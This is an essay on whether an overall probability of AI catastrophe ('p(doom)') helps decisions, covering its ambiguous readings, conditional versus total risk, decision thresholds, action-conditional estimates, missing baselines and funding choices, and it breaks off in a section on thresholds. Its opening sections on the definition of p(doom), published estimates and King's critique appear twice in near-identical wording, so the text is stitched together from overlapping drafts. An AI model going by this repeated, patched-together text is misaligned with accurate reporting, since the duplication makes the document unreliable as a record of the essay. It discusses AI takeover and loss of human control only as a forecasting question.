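# Whether an overall probability of AI catastrophe helps anyone decide, and what could replace it

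## What does p(doom) measure, and when does a number matter to a decision?

p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. Nobody has watched a thousand civilisations build advanced AI and counted the ones that died, so no observed frequency stands behind the figure. Someone who answers "20%" regards the catastrophe as about as likely as drawing a marked ball from an urn in which one ball in five carries a mark. Two people can look at the same evidence, answer 2% and 90%, and both report their beliefs accurately.

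The term "p(doom)" began around 2009 as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote publicly that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. By October the term was "suddenly mainstream", according to the economics writer Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

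Published p(doom) figures cover nearly the whole scale. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, said only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and told the same interviewer that such numbers are gut feeling. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions.

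### One phrase, many probabilities

The standard complaint about the ambiguity comes from King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. Isaac King listed some of the things a speaker might mean:

- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years
- the probability that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities), supposing someone does
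- the same, supposing someone builds superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability

King estimated that about ten more readings were in use. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the future, and some people include nuclear war and climate change. Each reading has its own crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger one. For a short deadline, the crux may be whether language models can become AGI. That question no longer matters once the speaker assumes superintelligence, and the crux becomes how hard it is to give such a system goals that people can live with.

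The event is as poorly defined as the date. In a comment under King's post, a reader imagines Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Both think that AI will very probably take power away from humanity and that it probably won't kill everyone. Their numbers differ by 85 points because only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether building AI is worth losing power.

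One person can also hold several answers, depending on what counts as doom. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that he saw a probability of close to a half that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a fifth that AI would take over. Barnard notes in *Taboo P(doom)* that some definitions of "doom" even include a future in which everyone lives a very good life but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the cosmos's potential value. The same figure could refer to that outcome or to everyone dying, though the two plausibly call for different precautions.

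The probability of an event depends on the time span, even when everyone agrees on what the event is. Wheatley's *There Are Such Things As Bad Questions* gives the example of the British lottery, where one ticket has about a 1 in 45 million chance of the jackpot, but someone who plays weekly for five million years has about a 99.7% chance of winning at least once. Harford cites a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The gap can be much wider. A commenter on the copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do good efficiently, pointed out that someone could coherently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100 if they believe that today's language models will never reach AGI but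 that AGI will be hard to align when it comes.

Over a long horizon, other dangers also matter. Wheatley points out that anyone who gives AI a 99.9% chance of destroying humanity is implicitly giving at most a 0.1% chance that anything else, including engineered plagues and nuclear war, destroys it first.

A p(doom) is also ambiguous because people can honestly report either the estimate their own reasoning supports or one adjusted for other people's views. Hinton said in 2024 that his own reasoning pointed to more than 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed.

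King wanted people to stop using the term "p(doom)", partly because it made their case less persuasive. King argued that most people find explicit probabilities odd, and that attaching one to a claim they already find odd makes both easier to dismiss. The term had also come to signal membership in a subculture. One reader replied that the belief behind the number identifies someone as a member far more strongly than the number does. Another doubted that anyone could explain why AI differs from other risky technologies without mentioning probabilities. I think most forecasters would say the readers had the better argument, but the exchange doesn't resolve the term's ambiguity.

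## What does p(doom) measure, and when does a number matter to a decision?

p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. Nobody has watched a thousand civilisations build advanced AI and counted the ones that died, so no observed frequency stands behind the figure. Someone who answers "20%" regards the catastrophe as about as likely as drawing a marked ball from an urn in which one ball in five carries a mark. Two people can look at the same evidence, answer 2% and 90%, and both report their beliefs accurately.

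The term "p(doom)" began around 2009 as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI could kill all humans and that the chance of this happening within the next decade was above 10%. By October the term was "suddenly mainstream", according to the economics writer Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

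Published estimates of p(doom) cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, said only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and called such numbers gut feeling. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions.

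### One phrase, many probabilities

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the things a speaker might mean:

- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years
- the probability that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities), supposing someone does
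- the same, supposing someone builds superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability

King estimated that about ten more readings were in use. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future, and many people also include nuclear war and climate change. Each reading also has its own crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question. For a short deadline, the crux may be whether language models can become AGI at all. If the speaker assumes superintelligence, the crux is instead how hard it is to give such a system goals that people can live with.

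The event is as poorly defined as the date. In a comment under King's post, a reader imagines Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Both think that AI will very probably take power away from humanity, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone, but only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. Although they expect the same outcome, Alice concludes from Bob's number that he expects humanity to stay in charge. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether building AI is worth humanity's loss of power.

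One person can also give several answers, depending on what counts as doom. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the probability of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI at close to a half, but the probability of AI taking over at only about a fifth. Barnard notes in *Taboo P(doom)* that some definitions of "doom" even include a future in which everyone lives a very good life but humanity fails to capture 99.99% of the value it could have had. The same figure can refer to that outcome or to universal death, which plausibly call for different precautions.

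The probability of an event depends on the time span, even when everyone agrees on what the event is. Wheatley's *There Are Such Things As Bad Questions* uses the example of the British lottery, where one ticket has about a 1 in 45 million chance of the jackpot. Someone who bought a ticket every week for five million years would have about a 99.7% chance of winning at least once. For AI, Harford cites forecasts made by AI systems in a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* described a coherent position with a much wider gap, in which today's language models will never reach AGI, but AGI will probably be hard to align when it does come. Someone who thinks so may give a low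 figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

The probability of AI doom over a long horizon also depends on other dangers. Wheatley points out that anyone who gives AI a 99.9% chance of dooming humanity leaves at most 0.1% for everything else that might do so first, including engineered plagues and nuclear war.

It can be unclear whose judgement a p(doom) contains, because people can honestly give either the number their own reasoning supports or one adjusted for what others think. Hinton said in 2024 that his own reasoning pointed to more than 50%, but that he came down to 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's views.

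King wanted people to drop the term altogether, partly because it made arguments about AI risk less persuasive. Most people find explicit probabilities odd, King argued, and attaching one to a claim they already find odd makes both easier to dismiss. King also argued that the phrase had come to signal membership in a subculture. One reader replied that the belief behind the number signals membership far more strongly than the number does. Another replied that nobody can explain why AI differs from other risky technologies without bringing in probabilities. These replies weaken the argument about persuasion but don't resolve the term's ambiguity. Tetlock's well-known remedy for ambiguity, as Harford describes it, is to tie a forecast to something observable and give it a deadline, though waiting for the deadline is an unsatisfactory test when the event would kill everyone.

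### Averaging over what people do

A date and a definition still leave one large thing open, which is how people will respond to the danger. Governments might sign a treaty, or companies might race. A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome given that some stated thing happens, such as a treaty. A total probability averages over everything people might do, weighting each response by how likely it is:

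P(doom) = sum over responses of P(response) × P(doom given response)

Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of a treaty that slows the most dangerous AI work. They put the risk of catastrophe at 5% with the treaty and 25% without it, so their overall probability is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 25% = 19%. A friend accepts both conditional figures but thinks the treaty is 80% likely, and gets 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9%. The first estimate is about twice the second only because they disagree about how likely the treaty is.

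Estimates of catastrophe depend on how people expect the world to respond. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes this century at one in six, assuming that humanity recognizes the problem and takes serious steps. He thought the risk would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual. Some people give a low p(doom) because they expect the world to become alarmed and slow down, while others assume that nobody reacts, without saying so. Critics of a single overall probability, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that averaging over these possible responses helps anyone choose what to do.

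### When a number changes the choice

A number matters to a decision when some plausible value of it would change which option is best. Weather forecasters have a simple model of this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to 1922. A council must decide whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs C, and ice on untreated roads costs the council L. If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so gritting is better when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

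The ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent is the threshold, the probability at which the best option changes. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* uses the case in which protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the probability exceeds 0.1. Suppose gritting the roads costs a council £10,000 and ice on untreated roads would cost it £100,000. If the probability of ice is 8%, the expected loss is £8,000 and the council should not grit. At 12%, the expected loss is £12,000 and it should. It should also grit at 60%, so raising the estimate from 12% to 60% doesn't help the council decide. The same change might matter a lot to a haulage firm whose protection costs a quarter of its loss, because the firm's threshold is 25%.

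*Cutting AI Safety down to size* sets the threshold for trying to get AI development paused at about a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe, and holds that differences above that level generally don't change what to do. For someone who accepts that threshold, a more precise estimate would not improve their decision about a pause if their honest range is 10% to 90%, but it could settle the decision if their range is 0.1% to 20%. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated AI regulation, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, so almost any proposed threshold would fall between them.

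### Umbrellas and rain dances

Gritting a road prepares for freezing weather without changing how likely it is, but much of what people do about AI is meant to change the probability of catastrophe. To decide whether to take such an action, knowing the level of risk isn't enough. People also need to estimate how much the action would change it.

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) distinguish the two situations using two hypothetical policymakers. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. This policymaker needs to know how likely rain is, but not what causes it. The other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, a decision that depends on whether dancing causes rain.

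Write X for the thing the policymaker chooses, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect on the payoff of doing a little more X is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action at a given level of rain. An umbrella's benefit depends on how hard it rains, so estimating this term requires a forecast of rain, Y. The second term multiplies how much rain matters by how much the action changes the rain, and estimating that change requires evidence about cause and effect. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change the rain. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance could only help by changing the rain.

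Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacement among older Americans, who benefit from surgery only if they live long enough to enjoy it. About 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months afterwards, so the operations look worthwhile on the whole. But surgeons choose patient by patient, and the overall average is close to useless for that choice. Among the tenth of patients whom a statistical model rated most at risk, about 24% died in that period. Giving those operations to suitable lower-risk patients instead would avert some 10,500 futile procedures a year and redirect $158 million. This would require a better forecast of who will die, but no new knowledge about what causes death.

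According to the paper, most decisions depend both on predicting an outcome and on knowing how the decision would change it. Decisions about AI vary in how much they depend on each. A worker wondering whether to pay into a pension that matures in 2060 cannot noticeably change the risk, so they need only a prediction, like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A foundation deciding whether to fund a safety laboratory mainly needs to know whether the funding would reduce the risk, just as someone paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing brings rain. A government deciding whether to allow a more powerful system needs both kinds of knowledge, because the benefits arrive only if nothing goes badly wrong, and allowing the system changes the odds of that.

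Conditional probabilities still need to be backed by causal evidence. In the treaty example, the risk was 5% with a treaty and 25% without one, but the treaty may not account for the whole 20-point difference. Governments calm enough to sign a treaty might have handled AI more carefully even without one, which would explain part of the difference.

### Three ways to state a reduction

An estimate of how much an action lowers the risk should specify whether the reduction is in percentage points or a fraction of the existing risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that even a small contribution to safety is worth making because cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is correct for a cut of 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's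 8.3 billion people is 8.3 million. If "0.1%" meant a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk were 10%, the expected number of lives saved would be 830,000.

A fall in risk from 20% to 18% can be measured in three ways. The percentage-point reduction is 2 points. The relative reduction, the share of the original risk removed, is a tenth. The third measure is the reduction in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. The odds fall from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.22, so their natural logarithm falls from −1.39 to −1.52, a reduction of 0.13.

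All of these describe the same event, and they part company as soon as somebody carries the result over to a different starting risk:

| Starting risk | After a cut of 2 points | After a cut of a tenth | After a fall of 0.13 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 88% | 81% | 88.8% |

When the risk is low, a relative cut and a log-odds cut are nearly the same, while a constant cut in percentage points is implausibly large and eliminates the risk. When the risk is high, the relative cut looks implausibly large. Which column is closest to the truth for a given project is an empirical question about how that project works.

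Whether p(doom) matters to a decision about a safety measure depends on whether the measure removes a share of the risk or a fixed amount. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of L, and the measure costs 1% of L. If the measure removes a tenth of the risk, its expected benefit is 0.1 × p × L, so it is worth buying only when p is above 10%. If it removes a fixed 2 percentage points, its expected benefit is 0.02 × L, twice its cost, so it is worth buying whether the risk started at 20% or 90%.

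## Why might a total probability say little about what to do?

The critics' argument is essentially that a total probability doesn't let anyone compare options. A government weighing a treaty needs to know the risk with the treaty and the risk without it. It cannot work out those two figures from the total, just as a shopper cannot work out the price of the bread from the total on a receipt.

Suppose Nora and Felix both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20%. Nora thinks that nations will probably coordinate to limit the most dangerous AI work, and that this would remove the risk. She sees a 25% chance that they fail, in which case she puts the risk at 80%. Her total is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 0% = 20%. Felix thinks the risk is 20% whatever nations do, perhaps because he expects the outcome to depend entirely on a technical problem that diplomacy can't solve.

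| | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nations coordinate | 0% | 20% |
| Risk if they fail to | 80% | 20% |
| Total probability | 20% | 20% |
| Gain from making coordination certain | 20 points | nothing |
| Gain from raising its chance from 75% to 80% | 4 points | nothing |
| Loss if coordination becomes impossible | 60 points | nothing |

Nora should be willing to give up a lot for a treaty, but this risk gives Felix no reason to give up anything.

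If T is the total and r₁ is the risk with coordination, making coordination certain lowers the risk from T to r₁, a gain of T − r₁. We can't work out that gain from T alone, but it can't exceed T, because r₁ can't be below zero. Someone whose total is 0.1% can't expect a treaty to remove more than 0.1 percentage points, so a low enough total can rule out an expensive precaution. A bad decision, however, can raise the risk by more than T. Nora's estimate, for example, would quadruple if the talks collapsed.

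For one kind of action, the total is all anyone needs. Suppose a research project would cut the risk by a tenth whether or not nations coordinate, without changing how likely they are to coordinate. Nora's 80% would become 72%, so her total would fall to 18%, as would Felix's. The critics' argument applies only to actions that work better in some circumstances than in others, or that change how likely those circumstances are, as treaties are designed to do.

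Nora and Felix are invented, but real people talk past each other in the same way. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked the alignment researcher Max Harms for his p(doom). Harms said between 80% and 95%, but insisted on the condition that the world keeps charging ahead. Shapira said his own figure was 50%, which already accounted for the possibilities of pausing and not pausing. The two may not disagree about AI at all. Someone who put the risk at 90% if the world charges ahead and 5% if it pauses would also get about 50% overall by giving a pause a 47% chance.

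*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, gives a starker example. It puts the total probability of doom at about 80%, and says the other 20% comes mostly from the US government making sure that nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. So its author regards doom as close to certain unless the government does this. An American official who hears only "80%" learns that the author is pessimistic, but not that most of the remaining chance depends on the US government.

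Adding a second probability, conditional on a specific change, fixes this. A commenter on LessWrong gave a 7% chance that any human would be alive in a hundred years, and 98% if somebody magically stopped all AI research. Even readers who disagree with both figures can tell that the commenter thinks stopping AI research would help.

### Yudkowsky's five objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for so long that some people assume he came up with p(doom). He wishes people would stop using it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) quotes his reasons from a thread on X:

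1. People should want "action-conditional doom", the risk given that somebody takes a particular action.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different models of how things work.
3. The intuitions behind the number are rough log-odds, and a mind that forces itself to express them that way may do itself violence.
4. Most people lack the elementary training in calibration (learning to make the things one calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) that would give their number a meaning.
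5. The number works socially as a kind of astrological sign, which doesn't help people think calmly about the underlying questions.

The complaints about actions and models would still apply if everyone were a superb forecaster, though the complaints about training and about forcing intuitions into numbers would not. Harford gives an example from Kees van der Heijden, who wrote a standard book on scenario planning. Van der Heijden once met strategic planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, and the forecast may well have been right. But the company needed to know whether customers would want that power in mainframes, which it sold, or in laptops and games consoles.

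Some commenters thought the objection about models went too far. One reader of a similar complaint said they would act very differently with a p(doom) below 20%, because a world that safe has different bottlenecks. That is probably true of this reader, whose number goes with a particular picture of AI. It doesn't carry over to someone else's 20%, because people can see different bottlenecks, as Nora does with diplomacy and Felix with engineering. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number more modestly, as a way to open a conversation. An employee of an AI company who says "less than 1%" probably hasn't encountered the arguments, while one who says "80%" is ready to talk about what people in that job should do. The author concedes that the number isn't very useful between two people who both know the basics.

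A commenter asked for a proper defence of Yudkowsky's dislike of putting numbers on intuitions, since numbers are clear and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. The check is valuable. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% overall and 80% if nations fail to coordinate, and thinks that failure is 50% likely. They have made a mistake, because the last two figures imply an overall probability of at least 40%. But nobody could catch the mistake from the 20% alone, so the value of checking is a reason to ask people for their conditional probabilities as well as p(doom).

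Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky was himself to blame for the talk of p(doom), since his essay "Death with Dignity" described humanity's prospects in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. He thinks people should ask each other what policy would be enough to prevent extinction. One commenter found that question baffling and thinks it perfectly reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, but still said that the valuable numbers in practice are risks given some state of the technical problem and some strategy for dealing with it.

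### Forecasting something one controls

Harms also objects that a forecast can hide the forecaster's power to act. In a 2026 essay he asked his readers how likely they were to say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next minute. A hidden observer might sensibly give odds, but the reader has no use for them and can simply decide whether to say it. Harms thinks humanity as a whole is in the reader's position, since people could, for now, just agree not to build the dangerous machines.

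Michael Nielsen had made much the same complaint in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He grew frustrated with the term when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own choices did not affect the outcome.

A probability can make sense even where people have power over the outcome, because a forecast can include the forecaster's own expected acts. Harms came close to denying this on Shapira's podcast. A commenter on the essay pointed out that they were alone and typing, with no reason to speak, so the chance that they would say "Zimbabwe" was near zero. Harms agreed, but kept the weaker claim that people who aren't paying attention to their power can lose sight of it when they make a forecast.

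The weaker claim matters most when other people act on the forecast. Harms had met people who gave a low p(doom) because they thought the danger was so obvious that humanity would surely slow down. Suppose one of them puts the risk at 60% if the world races and 2% if it is careful, and is 95% sure that it will be careful. The total is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%. A minister who hears "about 5%" decides that precautions aren't worth the trouble, although the speaker believes that caution lowers the risk by 58 percentage points. If enough ministers reason that way to bring the chance of caution down to 50%, the risk rises to 31%.

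A gloomy forecast can go wrong in the opposite way, by making itself true. Harms points out that when leaders of companies or countries say they don't expect their rivals to slow down, the rivals hear that the speakers don't intend to slow down either. He compares this to telling one's wife that there is an 8% chance of divorce within five years. She may take this as a sign of weak commitment and reply with 14%, and so on until they do divorce. Suppose every country would slow down if it expected the others to, and would race if it didn't. Then "everyone will race" and "everyone will slow down" would each be an accurate forecast if everyone believed it. With the figures above, the risk is 60% if everyone races and 2% if everyone slows down. Comparing these two risks would help the countries choose which outcome to aim for, while better forecasts of what they will do would not, and the two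 risks stay the same whatever the countries do.

One commenter thought Harms was blaming the forecast for a confusion in the audience. In the commenter's example, the captain of a school football team facing top professionals should try everything to win, but would be silly to expect a win. A reader of Nielsen's essay similarly argued that people ask whether their side is going to win a war and learn something from the answer, although the outcome depends hugely on what people choose to do. This reader also thought that p(doom) estimates that were too low caused a lot of harm, because staff at AI companies who expect things to work out have little reason to cause trouble.

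Both replies seem right about fatalism. A person can hold a high p(doom) and work hard to prove it wrong, and a high number motivates some people to start. But the war example also shows that a total probability doesn't help with every decision. A family deciding whether to leave the city can use the odds of defeat, but a general choosing between two attacks needs to know how each would change those odds.

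### Who can move the total?

The best reply to the critics is that most people are much more like the family than the general. One commenter on Harms's essay guessed that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their best and worst future choices. They agreed that international action would lower the risk a lot, but thought even their greatest effort would barely affect whether it happened. Another commenter used to tell people that it isn't sensible to give a probability that depends on one's own actions. When people asked whether the commenter really expected to shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of per cent, the commenter had to admit that this was a pretty good reply.

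If Nora can raise the chance of coordination by one in a million, she lowers the risk by a millionth of 80 percentage points, or 0.00008 points. Her total is therefore about 20% whether or not she acts. For any decision that takes the risk as given, such as how much to save for old age, she can use the total without worrying about what it assumes she will do.

But the reply doesn't help Nora decide whether to work on the problem. A cut of 0.01 percentage points, which the commenter treated as negligible, would save about 830,000 lives in expectation by the same arithmetic Gowers used for a larger cut. Her total and conditional figures are nearly the same, but whether she should spend her career on treaties depends on a difference too small to show up in the total.

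Some people also reject the premise that individuals have so little influence. They argue that like-minded people tend to reason alike, so someone who decides to act is in effect deciding for a whole group, as voters arguably do. Others doubt that anyone's decisions are that closely tied to a stranger's. Either way, the reply that one has little influence is much weaker for organisations that decide for large numbers of people.

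Governments are the clearest case. Nora thinks coordination makes an 80-point difference to the risk. No single government can bring coordination about alone, but a large one can probably wreck it, so the risk is much higher if that government refuses to cooperate than if it cooperates. The total lies somewhere between these two risks, depending on how likely the forecaster thinks the government is to cooperate. A government that used the total to decide whether to cooperate would therefore be relying on a guess about its own decision.

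AI companies are in a similar position. In *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, Wright (2026) noted that the warnings of September 2026 came from people who had spent their careers building the technology. Ronacher (2026) recounted in *P(doom)* that Amodei called that same week for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced systems, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted that too. Amodei's p(doom) is 10% to 25%, but the range alone doesn't show whether he assumed that the companies would slow down. If he did, the risk without a slowdown is presumably higher. If he assumed that they would carry on as before, a slowdown might remove most of the risk or hardly any. A rival chief executive would want to know which of these is true before agreeing to slow down.

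A company can also make a serious mistake by including its own expected acts in the total. Suppose its policy allows it to release a model when the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. The chief executive thinks that releasing the model would carry a 30% risk and holding it back a 1% risk, and is 90% sure that the company will hold it back. The total is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. That is under the limit, so the company may release the model, and if it does, it runs a 30% risk. The 3.9% is coherent, and an outsider could use it, but the company can't use it to decide on the release, because the figure is low only because the chief executive expects the company to hold the model back.

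A chief executive might answer that rivals would build the same system a few months later, so one company makes as little difference as one person. This could be true of some companies, though people who study the matter disagree. According to another researcher, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has talked about a change of chief executive at one AI company moving his p(doom) by double-digit percentage points. A company that justifies working on dangerous systems by saying its presence makes the outcome safer also can't claim that its choices hardly matter.

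Even "action-conditional doom" involves some averaging, because nobody controls everything. If a government takes action a, and others may respond in various ways b, then

P(doom given a) = sum over responses b of P(b given a) × P(doom given a and b)

A government estimating the risk of AI catastrophe should hold fixed only its own choice. An American government estimating the risk under an American pause has to average over what China would do, and a Chinese government weighing its own options has to average over what America would do. So no single figure could serve both governments, even if they agreed about every fact. Some researchers partly avoid this problem by stating the risk under a few named plans.

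### The missing baseline

For asteroids, there can be a standard figure for the risk if nobody does anything about it, and each government or company can work out how far its own plans would reduce that risk. A reader of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that estimates of extinction risk from AI should guide policy, explained why this doesn't work for AI.

Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth, and engineers are 99% sure they can divert it. The total probability of an impact is then 1%, but a government that cancelled the mission because 1% is small would raise it to 100%. The sensible figure to quote is the risk if nobody intervenes, which is well defined because the asteroid's approach doesn't depend on human action.

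Without human activity, the risk from AI is zero, because nobody builds it. The reader suspected that forecasters try to get round this by imagining that AI becomes more capable while work on safety stands still. But companies make their systems controllable and reliable in order to sell them, so nobody should expect that future. People also cause climate change, but there the line between business as usual and doing something about the problem is reasonably clear, because a firm with no outside incentive has no reason to care about its own emissions.

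Nielsen gives a reason to think the line is especially blurred for AI. Microsoft's early chatbot Tay was easy to provoke into saying terrible things. Alignment researchers made later systems such as ChatGPT harder to provoke, and Nielsen argues that this is much of why customers and investors wanted them. The work that made these systems better behaved therefore also brought more powerful ones closer. A forecaster who tries to estimate the risk without safety work would also have to assume a much smaller AI industry.

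Another reader objected that commercial motives have limits, since a factory farmer doesn't want all the cows to die, but nobody expects the farmer to treat them well. That suggests a possible baseline in which companies do only the safety work that is profitable. It is reasonable to ask about that baseline, but it would shift whenever customers became more demanding or courts awarded larger damages, so it couldn't serve as a fixed baseline the way the undisturbed asteroid does.

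The LessWrong post that quotes Yudkowsky proposes separating the overall risk from the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". This distinguishes how hard the problem is from how well humanity will handle it. A commenter replied that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the second figure could be far above the real risk, and that people would still quote it as a forecast. Harms's condition of "charging forth" is similarly loose, since companies that charge forth still do some safety work and the phrase doesn't specify how much.

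The lack of a baseline does not make probabilities useless for thinking about extinction from AI, though a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that it does. A council can compare a 20 mph speed limit with a 30 mph one without knowing how many people would die if nobody regulated traffic. A government can likewise compare two licensing rules for AI if it writes both down and, for each, counts the safety work that companies would do anyway.

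## Does the level of AI risk matter when money is divided among causes and projects?

A foundation must decide how much of its money should go to AI rather than to pandemics or malaria, and which AI projects to support. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony argued in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization* that the exact level of AI risk hardly matters to either decision. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of what the future could have been worth. Harsimony wrote that even a 1% chance of one from AI this century would make AI the largest such risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other such risks seem to fall below 1%. Harsimony also argued that the list of projects would look much the same at 1% as at 99%, since people probably need to try as many ways of making AI safe as they can, and quickly. The post challenged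 readers to name one project they would firmly reject at 1% to 10% but fund at 90% to 99%, or the other way round.

Whether AI ranks as the largest risk depends on whose estimates one uses. Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century, so someone who accepts that figure and puts AI risk at 1% would rank AI second. A commenter also pointed out that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on. Harsimony agreed, and knew of no work that estimated how much different projects would reduce p(doom).

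Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on prioritisation, replied that his experience was the opposite. He would rather have robust, widely believed estimates of the risk than billions of dollars for reducing it. He argued that funders need such estimates to set budgets for different causes, and that whether an action helps or harms can also depend on the level of risk. A company that races to build AGI may lower the chance that someone worse builds it first, but it raises the chance of an accident. Which effect is bigger depends partly on how likely an accident is.

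Shulman quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who said that if funders had good arguments that alignment would be very hard, they could put a huge amount of money into persuading people and pushing for coordination. With good arguments that it wouldn't be, they could instead speed up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely. That seems to meet harsimony's challenge, since hardly anyone would pay to speed up a technology they thought 95% likely to kill everyone.

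Information could plausibly be worth billions of dollars to a funder with a large enough budget. Suppose a funder has $10 billion and thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, spending the money on coordination lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, while giving it to a careful developer raises the risk by 1 point. If it is easy, coordination lowers the risk by only 0.1 points and the careful developer lowers it by 1. A funder who doesn't know which is true should choose coordination, for an expected reduction of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 points. A funder who finds out first can expect a reduction of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points. If extra money reduced risk at the same rate, the uninformed funder would need another $4.3 billion to do as well.

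This funder, though, learns how hard alignment is, which p(doom) only partly reflects. A funder who heard only Nora's 20% estimate might conclude that alignment is fairly easy and pay to speed up AI, even though Nora puts the risk at 80% if nations fail to coordinate.

### Asking for thresholds

Mo Putera found Shulman's reply unsatisfying because it contained no thresholds. In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question prompted by Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, Putera used made-up numbers to show the kind of thresholds he wanted. A p(doom) below 2% would favor racing for AGI with less concern about accidents, one above 10% would rule out racing, and anything in between would leave racing as a last resort.

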